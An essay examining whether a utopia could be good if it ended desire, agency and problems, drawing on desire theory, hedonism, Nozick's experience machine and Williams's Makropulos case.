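# Can a Utopia Be Good Without Ending Desire, Agency and Problems?

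## The objection to utopia and its three parts

A utopia is an imagined society far better than any that has existed. The English statesman Thomas More coined the word as the title of his *Utopia* (1516), about a fictional island. Widmer (1981) notes in *Utopia and Liberty* that the name is a pun on "good place" and "no place". Earlier ideal societies include the one in Plato's *Republic* and Cockaigne, a land of absurd natural abundance in folk tales. Edward Bellamy and H. G. Wells wrote influential utopias in the decades around 1900, and more recent writers have imagined technology ending scarcity and even death.

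Much of the criticism of utopias is political and holds that people who set out to build an ideal society tend to end up as a new ruling elite. In *The Utopian Dilemma in the Western Political Imagination*, Farrell (2023) separates this from what he calls the ethical problem of utopia, which is whether a rational social order would answer human desire even if somebody managed to build one. Some critics think it would not, arguing that its people would have nothing left to want, nothing to do and nothing to solve.

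### Must a utopia be perfect?

The ethical objection usually assumes that a utopia is perfect, but scholars disagree about whether the word implies perfection. The Oxford English Dictionary entry quoted in Suvin's *Defining the Literary Genre of Utopia* (1973) credits More's island with a "perfect social, legal and political system". The encyclopedia article *Utopias and Utopianism* also counts imaginary societies that are merely much closer to perfection than any real one. The historian Krishan Kumar defines utopia as a state of "impossible perfection" that is still in some sense within human reach. The sociologist Ruth Levitas requires only that a utopia express a desire for a better way of living. In *Technological Utopianism and the Idea of Justice*, Sand (2024) sympathises with Levitas, because a narrow definition excludes works that nearly everyone counts as utopias.

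*In Defense of Utopia* (Sargent, 2006) gives the bluntest denial that utopias are perfect. Sargent points out that "perfect" in English means finished and unchanging, and that hardly any utopian writer described a society like that. Bellamy's utopia had changed by the sequel, and Wells describes the one in *Men Like Gods* as changing rapidly. The only perfect utopias Sargent can think of are some myths of an earthly paradise and some late nineteenth-century pictures of heaven. He also mentions utopian punishments, such as More's islanders enslaving people for leaving town without permission and, in a dialogue of 1579, a judge who takes a bribe having his leg sawn off with a wooden saw.

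The sequel is stronger evidence than the punishments. The historian J. C. Davis, whose classification Yorke sets out in *Three Archetypes for the Clarification Of Utopian Theorizing*, defines utopia as an ideal society with perfect laws and institutions, in which nature and people remain as flawed as they are now. Such a society still has crooked judges, so it needs a penalty for them. But it cannot progress, since any change to the best possible institutions would make them worse. Only evidence of change therefore counts against Davis, and Sargent has some. Wells even required change, writing that a modern utopia "must be not static but kinetic", a stage in a long ascent. Sargent concedes that most utopias guard against *radical* change, which he finds unsurprising, since anyone who has finally got something to work will want to protect it. An objection that assumes utopias are perfect therefore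 applies to some of them, but not to the whole genre.

### The argument step by step

Stated as a chain of premises, the objection runs as follows.

1. No change could improve a utopia.
2. So every desire of the people in it is fulfilled.
3. So no one there has a reason to act, and no problem remains.
4. A good human life needs wanting, acting and problems.
5. So a utopia is not good.

In (2), a desire is "fulfilled" when what the person wants is the case, whether or not the person feels contented. If a woman wants her brother to recover from an illness and he does, her desire is fulfilled even if she never finds out.

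Sargent and Wells reject (1). The political theorist Judith Shklar accepts it, since she thinks a utopia is necessarily "a changeless, harmonious whole". Even if she is right, it does not follow that every desire is fulfilled. Davis's classification includes two societies that allow no improvement but whose people still want more. In his version of Cockaigne, nature gives without limit, yet the people are insatiable. In his utopia proper, as Sargent quotes him, the writer accepts that satisfactions are limited but wants are unlimited.

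Another reason (2) does not follow is that some desires cannot all be satisfied together. Farrell quotes Montesquieu's remark that people do not merely want to be happy, they want to be happier than other people. If two neighbours each want to be the happier one, at most one can get the wish, so even the best possible arrangement would leave at least one of them disappointed. To reach (2), the critic has to replace "nothing could be better than this" with "nothing is lacking", a much stronger claim that few utopian writers made.

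The step from (2) to (3) assumes that people act only to get what they do not yet have, but they also often act to maintain something. A father's desire to go on bringing up his daughter well, for example, is fulfilled only as long as he keeps doing so. Sand similarly says that caring for friends and family looks like an endless task, and follows the philosopher Susan Wolf in counting these relationships among the projects that give a life meaning. The step is easier to defend for what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "solved world", where technology leaves little need for human effort.

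The oldest defence of premise (4), the ethical premise, is what Farrell calls the heroic view. On this view, life without a struggle for distinction would lack meaning and interest, and happiness reliably administered to everyone would be beneath human dignity. John Danaher, a philosopher of technology who is otherwise friendly to utopian thinking, gives a less warlike version in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thinks that without some unease about the present and some hope of improving it, people would have little reason to get out of bed.

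Sand disagrees with Danaher and doubts that boredom and stagnation are bad in themselves. He finds stagnation far less troubling when people drift into it because they already have every good than when a government imposes it. He asks the reader to imagine a world where health and justice are complete and no objectively valuable task is left. In that world, he writes, either all human life has become meaningless or the question of meaning has become obsolete. This gives the defender of utopia a possible reply, but it hardly refutes the critic. The critic can choose the first option, and Sand gives no argument against doing so.

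If (3) and (4) are both true, (5) follows. According to (4), wanting, acting and having problems are each necessary for a good life, so a critic only needs to show that a utopia would destroy one of them. A defender has to show that a utopia can keep all three, or that people can live well without the missing one.

### Losing one without the others

Critics often treat the loss of desire, of agency and of problems as a single misfortune. They can happen separately.

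Satiation is the state in which a person forms no further wants. The film *WALL-E* comes close to showing satiation without a loss of agency or an end to problems. Humanity has left Earth for spacecraft on which robots feed and entertain the passengers, who have grown so comfortable that they no longer wish for anything to be different. Danaher reads this as a trap, while Sand thinks the passengers could presumably withdraw from it but don't care to. On Sand's reading, they are close to satiated but have kept their agency, which is the capacity to choose ends and act on them. Agency in this sense is different from being effective or being needed, so a retired surgeon whom no hospital calls any more still has all of it. Problems also remain, because the passengers have left behind a ruined Earth, which a robot is cleaning up.

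In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, people lose their agency. The World State shapes its citizens' desires from birth and exiles nonconformists to remote islands, where they can influence nobody. Two of the exiles, Bernard Marx and Helmholtz Watson, lack the power to act on ends of their own. They are plainly not satiated, since they want a life that the state will not permit, and the state still has the problem of dealing with people like them.

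Fiction that removes problems but leaves desire and agency intact is harder to find, because a plot usually needs a problem. The story in *My Favorite Depiction of Utopia* comes close. A man learns that he can now have anything he wants at once, "except insofar as it affects other thinking people". A helper asks whether he is in pain, he admits that his knee has hurt since childhood, and with his permission she makes the pain vanish. Then she offers to help him think through what else he would like to change. He still wants things and decides on each change to his own life, but ordinary need has gone. The exception for other people leaves some difficulties (he cannot order someone to love him), so the story separates problems from desire and agency only for wishes that concern nobody else.

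A remedy for one loss may therefore do nothing for another. Giving the *WALL-E* passengers new problems would be pointless if they did not want to solve them, and giving Marx and Watson more comforts would not make them free.

### How strong is the charge?

Critics also mean claims of very different strength when they say that utopia fails.

Some mean that the idea of utopia is self-contradictory, like the idea of a largest whole number. To show this, they would need every step of the argument to hold by logic or by the meaning of its terms, and (4) to be true of every possible good life. The idea can also seem contradictory because the word has two meanings. Yorke, citing Levitas, notes that most dictionaries define "utopia" both as the best imaginable society and as an impossible scheme. Someone who confuses the two definitions will conclude that the best society is impossible, but only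 because of how the word is defined.

On the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, the philosopher Agnes Callard and the economist Robin Hanson discuss a man who visited a model community for a day, liked it so much that he stayed for a week, and then felt "incredible relief" on leaving. Hanson suggests that if utopia is hard to realise, or even incoherent, people know much less than they suppose about what they want. But the visitor's relief is at most evidence about him, and perhaps about others like him, not evidence that utopia is incoherent.

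That is the more modest charge that beings like us could not live well in a utopia, even if other creatures could. Premise (4) then becomes a claim about human psychology, so facts can bear on it, and Farrell offers several. People who are free to amuse themselves form teams and imitate war. Storytellers dwell on misery and strife. Hundreds of millions of people in rich countries enjoy comforts that Napoleon could not have bought, yet they measure themselves against their neighbours and are not necessarily satisfied. The last is the best evidence because it comes from people's lives rather than the stories they enjoy, and enjoying a tragedy on stage does not show that people want one in their own lives.

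This evidence also creates a problem for the critic, however. If people keep comparing and competing amid plenty, they will presumably do so in utopia too, and then (2) and (3) are false of them. A critic who relies on restless human nature to support (4) cannot also assume that a good enough society would end that restlessness. The critic is left with the heroic complaint that a utopia would have to suppress part of human nature, which Farrell takes seriously without endorsing the heroic ethic. He treats the conflict as a real dilemma and cites the political theorist George Kateb, who assessed the utopian's possible replies to the heroic critique in a 1963 book and had changed sides within a decade.

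The weakest charge is that no one has described a utopia attractively. The anthropologist David Plath opened a book with the words "Utopia is a bore", and George Orwell wrote an essay on why imagined paradises do not appeal. Yorke asks which utopias Plath means, and whether he is calling them dull to live in or dull to read about. Karnofsky tested descriptions of utopia on several hundred people, and none averaged as high as 4 out of 5. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, he blames the task of describing utopia rather than the idea itself. He may be wrong about the cause, but a tedious book about a society does not show that life in it would be tedious, let alone that the society is impossible.

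### Well-being and flourishing

Whether people could *live well* in a utopia depends on what living well is. Philosophers use "well-being" for whatever makes a life go well for the person who lives it. "Flourishing" means a life that goes well as a whole, and the word usually covers activity and relationships as well as feelings. Premise (4) is much more plausible on some of the main theories of well-being than on others.

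Hedonism is the theory that only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life go well, so hedonists value wanting and striving only as ways to gain pleasure or avoid pain. Perfectionists hold that a good life develops and exercises characteristic human capacities. This makes activity part of the good life itself and gives (4) its strongest support. According to objective list theories, several things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them, so the truth of (4) depends on what is on the list. Proponents of the capability approach judge a society by people's real opportunities to do or be what they have reason to value, so they would consider a utopia that closed off those opportunities a failure even if nobody in it minded.

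Finally, desire theory holds that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. On this theory, (2) describes the best possible life, so the critic must explain how the same fact can be where utopia starts to go wrong.

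## What it means for every desire to be satisfied

Premise (2) of the argument against utopia is that every desire of the people in it is fulfilled. This doesn't imply that they are permanently pleased or that they no longer want anything. Contentment is a feeling, and people can have it because they wrongly believe they have what they want. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a version of desire theory on which an unfulfilled desire is bad for someone even if they falsely believe that it is fulfilled. A novelist who wants to write well, and whose friends lie to her that her dull books are good, is contented even though her desire is unfulfilled.

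People can also get what they wanted and feel nothing. *The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood, 2005) cites the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's complaint that the things we most strongly desire often turn out to be "Dead Sea apples", "mere dust and ashes in the eating".

Satiation, in which no new wants form, differs from having every want met instantly. If wants arrive at a steady rate, the average number open at any moment is the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each takes to meet. A woman who forms ten new wants a day, each taking half a day to meet, has on average 10 × 0.5 = 5 open wants. If a machine met each want the moment she formed it, she would have no open wants, although ten would still arrive every day. If she were satiated, none would arrive, and she would have no open wants once the old ones had been met. Her list of open wants would be empty in both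 cases, so it could not show whether she still formed new ones.

She may also go on wanting what she already has, such as the garden she has planted. If each desire lasts three days after the machine fulfills it, she has about thirty fulfilled desires at any moment and no unfulfilled ones. Premise (2) is true of her even though she is far from satiated.

A person who asks for nothing can still have unsatisfied desires. Severe depression can leave people with little drive to pursue anything, and some critics object that desire theory therefore implies that depression is harmless. Mariqueo-Russell (2023) replies in *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being* that strong desires do not always motivate people strongly, and that people have standing desires to feel some ways and not others. A depressed man who stays in bed may have many unfulfilled desires that he cannot bring himself to act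 on.

### How desire theory counts

The simple version of desire theory that Heathwood defends counts only basic desires, meaning desires for something for its own sake. If I want to switch on the CD player only in order to hear a band, then hearing the band is what benefits me. Each satisfied basic desire adds its intensity to the person's well-being and each frustrated one subtracts its intensity:

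well-being = total intensity of satisfied desires − total intensity of frustrated desires

Heathwood adds that a desire is satisfied only while the person still has it. Someone who wants fame today and gets it tomorrow, when he no longer cares, gains nothing. This answers the problem of the Dead Sea apples, because the desire has gone by the time its object arrives. Mariqueo-Russell thinks the better answer is that some desires are conjunctive, meaning they are for two things together. A man who wants to get a job and enjoy it has only half of what he wanted if the job bores him.

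This theory is "actualist", since it counts the desires people really have. The idealised version counts the desires they would have if they were fully informed and made no errors of reasoning. Its appeal is clearest when someone wants to drink from a river without knowing that it is polluted. Heathwood thinks the actualist can explain this case too. Quenching the thirst is good in itself, but the illness that follows frustrates so many other desires that the drink is bad for the person overall. This seems right, but the two versions disagree more seriously about desires that cause no later trouble, such as those a society has trained its members to have.

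Heathwood still suspects that simple actualism is false, for another reason. Parfit imagined wishing a stranger on a train well and never hearing of him again, and it is hard to believe that the stranger's success improves the well-wisher's life. One response is to count only desires about the person's own life, which Parfit calls the Success Theory. He notes that someone might want her life to be one in which all her desires are fulfilled, whatever they are about, and he advises the Success Theorist to reply that this desire is not really about her own life. Under the Success Theory, a utopia could leave many wishes about distant people unfulfilled without making anyone's life worse.

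### Many desires or few

In *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, Hemmerich (2023) argues that desire theories need an aggregation principle, a rule for combining a person's separate desires into one verdict, and distinguishes four candidates. The choice matters a great deal for utopia because different rules can rank the same lives differently. Suppose a hermit has one satisfied desire of intensity 2 and no others, while a musician has ten desires of that intensity, nine of them satisfied. Heathwood's sum, which subtracts the total intensity of unsatisfied desires from that of satisfied ones, gives the hermit 2 and the musician 18 − 2 = 16. By the share of desires satisfied, the hermit does better, with 100 per cent against 90.

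The hermit also scores higher if only frustrated desires count, with 0 to the musician's −2. *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (Fehige, 1998) defends the view behind this rule, antifrustrationism, which holds that having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference, other things being equal.

On a desire theory of wellbeing, a life in which every desire is satisfied need not be the best possible life. For a given set of desires, satisfying them all is the best outcome. But if wellbeing is the sum of satisfactions, someone with more or stronger desires can be better off even if some are frustrated.

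Adding up satisfied desires also has an awkward consequence, which Parfit illustrated with an offer to make someone an addict. The addict would wake every morning with a very strong desire for an injection that is neither pleasant nor painful, and would satisfy it at once from an ample supply. The sum would rise every day, yet almost nobody would think the addict's life had improved. Parfit considered counting only "global" desires, which are about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. Most people have a global desire not to be an addict, so on this view the addiction would make them worse off. Counting only global desires doesn't favour having many desires or few, since some people want a busy life and others a simple one.

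Antifrustrationism is harder to believe. It holds that satisfied desires can never outweigh a frustrated one, which implies that a thousand wonderful years with one hour of boredom are slightly worse than no life at all. Someone who accepts this will see nothing wrong with a satiated population, but someone who thinks each satisfied desire makes a life better will think such people are missing a great deal, and will prefer a society where people keep forming new desires and can satisfy them.

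### Tranquillity or progress

The Greek philosopher Epicurus, who taught around 300 BC, recommended having few desires. In the *Letter to Menoeceus* he separates natural desires from groundless ones, and then separates the natural desires that are necessary (for happiness, for a body free of discomfort, or for life itself) from those that are merely natural. The aim is health of body and tranquillity of mind. A person who has both has no need to go looking for something that is lacking. Cicero, whose account EpicureanFriends' *Ethics* quotes, reports the further claim that once all pain has gone, pleasure can vary but cannot increase. This is an early claim of value saturation, the point at which more of a good adds no further value. (The economist Frank Ramsey later assumed a ceiling of the same general kind, which he called Bliss, in a theory of saving.)

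In *Of the Difference of Manners*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes writes that happiness is the continual progress of desire from one object to another, and "consisteth not in the repose of a mind satisfied". He adds that a man whose desires have ended can no more live than one whose senses have stopped.

Epicurus and Hobbes disagree less about satiation than this suggests. Epicurus's wise man still gets hungry, and Epicurus says that bread and water give the highest pleasure to a hungry person. The wise man keeps having new wants, but they are few and easy to meet. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, Epicurus wants to lower the arrival rate, and Hobbes thinks it cannot fall to zero while a person is alive.

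Hobbes's main reason is insecurity. People want to be sure of satisfying their future desires, and they keep seeking power because they cannot otherwise be sure of keeping what they have. A secure utopia would remove much of this motive. But Hobbes also observes that kings who have made themselves safe go on to want fame, ease or admiration. In *Part I* of *Leviathan*, he adds that because the body changes continually, the same things cannot always arouse the same appetites. This physical reason would still apply in a utopia. Whether most people's wants are unlimited in amount is a separate question that surveys could help answer.

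The weak point in Epicurus's view is his claim that pleasure can't increase once pain is gone. A man who is free of pain and then hears a piece of music he loves seems better off than before, and calling the difference "variation" doesn't explain why he would be sorry to miss it. Hobbes describes people more persuasively, but his view does little to help the critic of utopia. If new desires always arise, people whose every present desire is satisfied will soon want something else, and they will have a reason to act unless someone or something meets each new want for them.

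### Schopenhauer's pendulum

The nineteenth-century philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer thought that neither side of this dispute could win. He argued that all willing comes from lack, and that lack is painful. When people get what they want, the wish disappears, and if no new wish replaces it they fall into boredom, which he considered just as bad. He concluded that human life swings between pain and boredom like a pendulum. He also thought people suffer least when satisfaction follows the wish neither too quickly nor too slowly, so he would expect the woman with the instant machine to be bored.

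Schopenhauer's argument works only if all wanting is painful, and some wanting is not. A child looking forward to a holiday wants something she does not yet have and may enjoy the wanting. Other desires involve no lack, such as a walker's desire to go on walking. Schopenhauer thinks such a wish must end once it is satisfied, while Heathwood counts a desire as satisfied only if it continues. If Schopenhauer were right about every desire, nobody would ever gain anything by Heathwood's sum. The walker is a counterexample, because the desire to walk lasts throughout the walk.

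Schopenhauer also claims that satisfaction is merely relief, so pleasure can never be more than the end of a want. But he makes an exception for the enjoyment of beauty and of pure knowledge, which does not begin in want and need not end in satiety. He thinks only a few people are capable of it, and only for moments. That still leaves open how much of this happiness there could be, and a society that taught everyone to enjoy art might have much more of it than his did.

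Boredom is the stronger half of Schopenhauer's case. He points to rich people who try to kill time, and to the Philadelphia prison system, where solitary confinement drove some prisoners to suicide. The prisoners are poor evidence because they had lost company and occupation and surely wanted both. The idle rich are a better example, but Heathwood observes that a bored person necessarily wants to be doing something else. He therefore has an unfulfilled desire, even if he cannot name what he would rather do. Schopenhauer may be right that easy satisfaction leads to boredom. That would show that a society which satisfies people too easily will fail to keep all their desires fulfilled, so (2) would be false of it, but it would not show that people can have everything they want and be miserable because of it.

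### Mill's question

In his *Autobiography*, John Stuart Mill recalls that from 1821 he wanted to be "a reformer of the world", and that he congratulated himself on choosing an aim so distant that he could always make progress and never exhaust it. In the autumn of 1826, aged twenty, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the changes he hoped for in institutions and opinions could happen instantly. His answer was "No!", and he felt that he had nothing left to live for. He came to fear that the flaw was in life itself. He wondered whether, if reformers succeeded and everyone was free and physically comfortable, the pleasures of life would cease to be pleasures without struggle and privation to sustain them.

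Mill was not in a good state to judge whether success would make him happy. By his own account he was already in "a dull state of nerves" and could not enjoy what usually pleased him. Even music, which had delighted him since childhood, stopped giving him pleasure, and the success of his reforms could not explain that loss. During this period he also worried seriously that composers would run out of tunes.

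Mill's question was also not quite about having every desire fulfilled. He wanted to be a reformer, and much of his enjoyment had come from the thought of struggling alongside others. If the reforms had happened at that instant, he would have lost his part in them. Robin Hanson suggests more generally on Minds Almost Meeting that people may want to get things *through* struggle, so giving them the thing and some unconnected struggle would not satisfy them. Mill may have answered "No!" because he had just imagined his most important desire being frustrated.

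Mill's recovery counts against his fear that pleasure depends on privation. It began when he wept over a passage in the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel in which a boy promises to be everything to his family after his father's death. In 1828 he read Wordsworth and found in the poems a source of joy that had no connection with struggle or imperfection and would grow richer with every improvement in people's condition. This was one man's experience in a world that still badly needed reform, so it cannot prove that a whole society could live like that.

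Mill concluded that people find happiness only by aiming at something other than their own happiness, such as the happiness of others or an art they pursue for its own sake. If he was right, a society in which nobody had any aim left would be unhappy, even if nobody lacked anything. But an art can supply such an aim without anyone being poor or sick.

### Wanting to lack something

Some desires make complete fulfilment logically impossible. Suppose a woman wants it to be true that at least one of her desires is unfulfilled. If she also wants a house and doesn't have one, the missing house fulfils this odd desire. But if all her other desires are fulfilled, there is a contradiction whether or not the odd one is. If it is fulfilled, then none of her desires is unfulfilled, so she doesn't have what she wanted and it is unfulfilled. If it is unfulfilled, then one of her desires is unfulfilled,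 which is what she wanted, so it is fulfilled.

The paradox disappears if we add one word, so that she wants at least one of her *other* desires to be unfulfilled. If all the others are fulfilled, this one is unfulfilled, without contradiction. But she can never have all her desires fulfilled, because either this one or one of the others will be unfulfilled.

A critic could use the second case against anyone who promises a society in which every possible desire is fulfilled, but the objection is minor. Only one of the woman's desires goes unfulfilled, and by Heathwood's sum she loses only as much well-being as that desire is strong. People who say they would hate to have nothing left to want probably have a less paradoxical wish, which is to have something to look forward to. A society can provide that by leaving some desires unsatisfied for a while.

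Heathwood discusses a related problem, the desire to be badly off. A man who feels guilty about past crimes takes a hard, boring and insignificant job to punish himself, which makes him miserable. Desire theory seems to imply that the job is good for him, because he wanted to be badly off and now he is. Heathwood accepts that satisfying this desire is good for the man in itself. But the frustrations of his working day must outweigh that good, because otherwise he would not be badly off and the desire would not be satisfied. The job is therefore bad for him overall. It also follows that no society could satisfy this desire together with all his others.

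The paradox returns if the desire to be badly off is strong enough. Heathwood imagines a person with two frustrated desires of intensity 3, whose well-being is −6, and who wants with intensity 10 to have negative well-being. Satisfying that desire would raise her total to −6 + 10 = 4, which is not negative, so the desire would not be satisfied. He replies that everyone faces this problem, because a person whose only desire is that none of her desires be satisfied produces a paradox without any theory of well-being. Perhaps nobody can have such a desire, though it seems that they could. He leaves the puzzle unsolved, which is reasonable, because a flaw in the idea of desire itself would give no special reason to reject desire theory or utopia.

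### Desires shaped to fit

A society can reduce unfulfilled desires by giving people what they want or by getting them to want less. A girl who grows up where no girl goes to school may never want to go. Philosophers call desires that people have scaled down to fit their circumstances "adaptive preferences", and the World State in *Brave New World* deliberately produces something similar. One objection to defining well-being as fulfilled desire is that it implies these people are doing well and that a tyrant could build a utopia through effective conditioning.

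The girl is the easier case for the desire theorist. Heathwood compares a man who likes background music and mashed potatoes with a twin who likes Mozart and fine cooking. The first man may get bored and have no other tastes to fall back on, and he may never want anything as intensely as his twin wants Mozart. So he can be worse off than his twin even though he gets what he wants. In the same way, the girl may miss many strong desires that schooling would have given her and helped her satisfy. This reply depends on adding up satisfactions, so someone who counts only the share of desires fulfilled, or only the frustrated ones, can't use it. Heathwood also accepts that a person who will never be able to afford the symphony is probably better off with modest tastes. That may be sound advice for her, but it doesn't excuse a society that could have made the symphony affordable.

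Thorough conditioning is a harder case. Heathwood discusses a man who wants a haircutting gadget only because he watched late-night advertisements. If the man stops wanting it when it arrives, it does him no good. If he remains pleased with it and can afford it, Heathwood says it has made him better off, however the desire arose. Heathwood can make sense of calling a desire "inauthentic" only if that means it conflicts with many of the person's other desires. That explains what is wrong with much advertising, but it doesn't help with someone whom the state has conditioned from birth, because her desires all fit together.

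The forum post *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* considers a pill that replaces a person's desires with ones that are easier to satisfy. It argues that the pill could be worse for someone who prefers to honour her present desires and attachments, even if it would give her more satisfaction over her lifetime. This is a good reason not to give the pill to an adult who objects, but it doesn't apply to a child conditioned from birth, who never had any earlier desires to honour.

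An idealised theory seems to handle this case better, because it appeals to what the conditioned woman would want if she knew all the facts, including how the state had trained her. She might be horrified, or she might still prefer the life she has, because conditioning can shape how she interprets the facts. To rule out the second response, the theorist has to say which desires an ideal adviser may keep and which to discard. If the theorist discards some desires because they are for worthless things, the theorist is relying partly on an objective list theory.

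Heathwood would accept that the woman is well off and look for the fault in something other than her well-being. He says that the life of a man who wants only to count blades of grass may lack excellence without lacking well-being, and that people also care about dignity, achievement and character. This position is consistent, but anyone judging whole societies by desire theory could not then say that the World State's contented citizens have lives that are bad *for them*. They would have to condemn the state by some other standard.

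## Pleasure, boredom and endless time

Hedonists would agree with Heathwood that the World State's contented citizens are well off. Hedonists count only pleasure and pain, so they would not need to ask where anyone's desires came from. The University of Notre Dame's *The Experience Machine* quotes the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who called pleasure "the only good". On the simplest version of hedonism, we calculate well-being by multiplying the strength of each pleasure by how long it lasts, doing the same for each pain, and subtracting the total pain from the total pleasure. An hour of pleasure at strength 4 followed by half an hour of pain at strength 2 comes to 4 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 3.

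A hedonist's utopia is a society in which these totals are as high as possible. It might be full of art, love and science because people enjoy them, but a drug that gave the same pleasure would be just as good. Premise (4), that a good life needs wanting, acting and problems, is then false unless pleasure depends on them. A critic can argue that pleasure fades once nothing is wrong, as George Orwell did, or that pleasure would not be enough even if it lasted, as the American philosopher Robert Nozick did.

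### Does happiness need contrast?

In an essay published in *Tribune* in December 1943 under the pseudonym John Freeman, Orwell suggests that people can describe happiness, and perhaps imagine it, only as relief from effort or pain. He compares the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks that happiness consists in not having toothache. The Cratchits in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* seem truly happy at their Christmas dinner, he argues, because for once they have enough to eat. He gives other examples of happiness as relief: overworked people pictured heaven as endless rest, and medieval poets sang about spring because it brought milk and fresh meat after months of salt pork. Orwell also considers the utopias of Wells and William Morris, the rational horses in *Gulliver's Travels* and several religious heavens, and doesn't find one where an ordinary person would want to stay.

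Most of this evidence is about what writers can describe, and the Cratchits are as fictional as Wells's utopians. The medieval spring is better evidence, since real people enjoyed fresh milk more after going without it. But it shows only that contrast makes a pleasure stronger, not that pleasure depends on it. Orwell also did not conclude that people should stop trying to improve the world. He thought the real aim of socialism was human brotherhood, and that happiness might always be a by-product.

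The British philosopher David Pearce accepts that people need contrast but denies that they need suffering. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) he proposes using biotechnology to replace pain with what he calls gradients of bliss. People's feelings would still rise and fall with events, but even their worst moments would be pleasant. If a woman's days now range from −4 to 4, where 0 is neutral, they might range from 2 to 10 after the change. The gap would still be eight points, so she could still tell when something had gone badly and look forward to something better.

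Orwell could answer that she would get used to it, and that a day at 2 would start to hurt. Pearce points to people who are depressed for years and have better and worse days without ever feeling well. Misery apparently doesn't need pleasure as a contrast, and he sees no reason why the reverse should be true. He also mentions the few people who are cheerful nearly all the time and still respond to what happens to them. These cases make gradients of bliss believable for some individuals, but nobody knows whether a whole population could live like that.

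Another worry is that a mother whose child died would feel mild pleasure at worst. Many people would rather grieve. A hedonist can say that grief is useful, or that it honours the child, but not that grieving is in itself better for the mother.

### The experience machine

Nozick's best-known argument against hedonism, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), imagines a machine that can give people any experience they like. The user floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain and thinks she is writing a great novel or making a friend. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* prefers a 1989 version, in which the choice is for life, she will forget having made it, and other people can have machines too, so nobody needs her to stay behind. If only pleasure matters, she should plug in. Nozick thought most people would refuse, because they want to do things,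 not just experience doing them.

A majority's refusal doesn't prove hedonism false, any more than the popularity of wealth proves that everyone ought to want it. The argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. If people care about reality for its own sake, the best explanation may be that contact with reality is good for them. Hedonists therefore look for other explanations for the refusal.

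In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put Nozick's original case to 79 first-year students, and 66 chose reality. But about a third of those who refused the machine had ignored the terms of the story, for example by worrying that it would break down. Others cited responsibilities to their families, although Nozick had told them to leave those aside. Philosophers are no better at following the instructions, according to a study by Löhr described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He found failures of this kind in 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the laypeople.

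Another explanation is status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for keeping things as they are. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave, The Chronicle of Higher Education reported. When he told them nothing about their real life, 46 per cent chose to stay. When real life meant a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent stayed. When it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50 per cent stayed. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, whether or not it is virtual, and he again cites status quo bias in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025).

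His samples were tiny. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) reports 24 students per version, so the difference between 46 and 50 per cent is one student. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13 per cent chose reality in the reversed case but does not mention the prison, and this omission makes the reversal look much more dramatic than it was. The Monaco version is more interesting, because half the students turned down a life that was both real and luxurious, though this need not be a bias. The philosopher Basil Smith points out that someone who leaves the machine loses every friend and relative she has known, and it is reasonable to want to keep them.

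Weijers tried to remove the bias in steps. Only 16 per cent of his students had accepted Nozick's machine. Rewriting the story to reduce irrelevant worries raised the figure by 16 percentage points. Asking the students what a stranger called Boris should do, instead of what they would do themselves, added another 12. In the last version, Boris had already spent half his life in a machine, so neither option was the status quo. That added 12 more, bringing the total to about 55 per cent. An earlier run of the last two versions, with 217 students, also produced a 12-point gap. Status quo bias therefore seems to be real but to explain less than half of the total change, unless choosing for a stranger also reduces it.

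Boris's life in the machine was also far more enjoyable than his real one. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, made the two lives equally happy and asked 81 people online to choose between them for him, and 73 chose reality. Rowland thinks many people believe that reality is good for us but that a large enough gain in pleasure can outweigh it. Respondents could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 said in their comments that it made no difference. More seriously, Boris gave up no happiness by living in reality, so even someone 99 per cent sure that hedonism is true should choose the real life for him, in case hedonism is false. The result therefore shows that people give reality some weight, but it does not show how much.

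Weijers later found that much of people's reluctance to enter an experience machine comes from concern for others. In an online survey of 140 Americans, 42 per cent said that accepting a permanent place in a machine would be best for them. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, and 68 per cent of this group accepted. In a study by Hindriks and Douven, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, 29 per cent would choose the machine, but 53 per cent would choose a pill that gave the pleasure without replacing the world around them.

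These surveys weaken Nozick's argument but give hedonists little support, because people who accept the machine may do so for its apparent adventures and friendships rather than because they think only pleasure matters. Anyone designing a utopia can expect many people to accept a good deal of artificial pleasure, but far fewer to accept it if it means losing the people they love.

### The Makropulos case

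Nozick assumed that the machine would go on pleasing its users, but the British philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that anything could please a person forever. In a 1973 essay he discussed Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek, who has taken an elixir of life and is 342 years old. Everything bores her, and singing and silence are the same to her. She refuses another dose and dies. Williams thought she was bored because everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character had already happened to her.

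He explained this by distinguishing two kinds of desire. A *conditional* desire is one that a person has on the assumption that she will go on living, such as wanting painkillers or a warm coat. A *categorical* desire gives her a reason to go on living in the first place, such as wanting to finish a book or see her children grow up. Elina has run out of categorical desires. Williams thought the same would happen to anyone who lived for ever, and his argument is a dilemma:

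- If her character stays the same, only a limited range of things can interest her, and in endless time she will exhaust them.
- If her character keeps changing, new things will interest her, but the later person may care about nothing that she cares about now. She then has little reason to want that future, and may not even be the person living in it.

The argument doesn't apply to a utopia whose people live to about eighty. But someone who could have any experience on request might get through everything that interests a person of her character in much less than three centuries.

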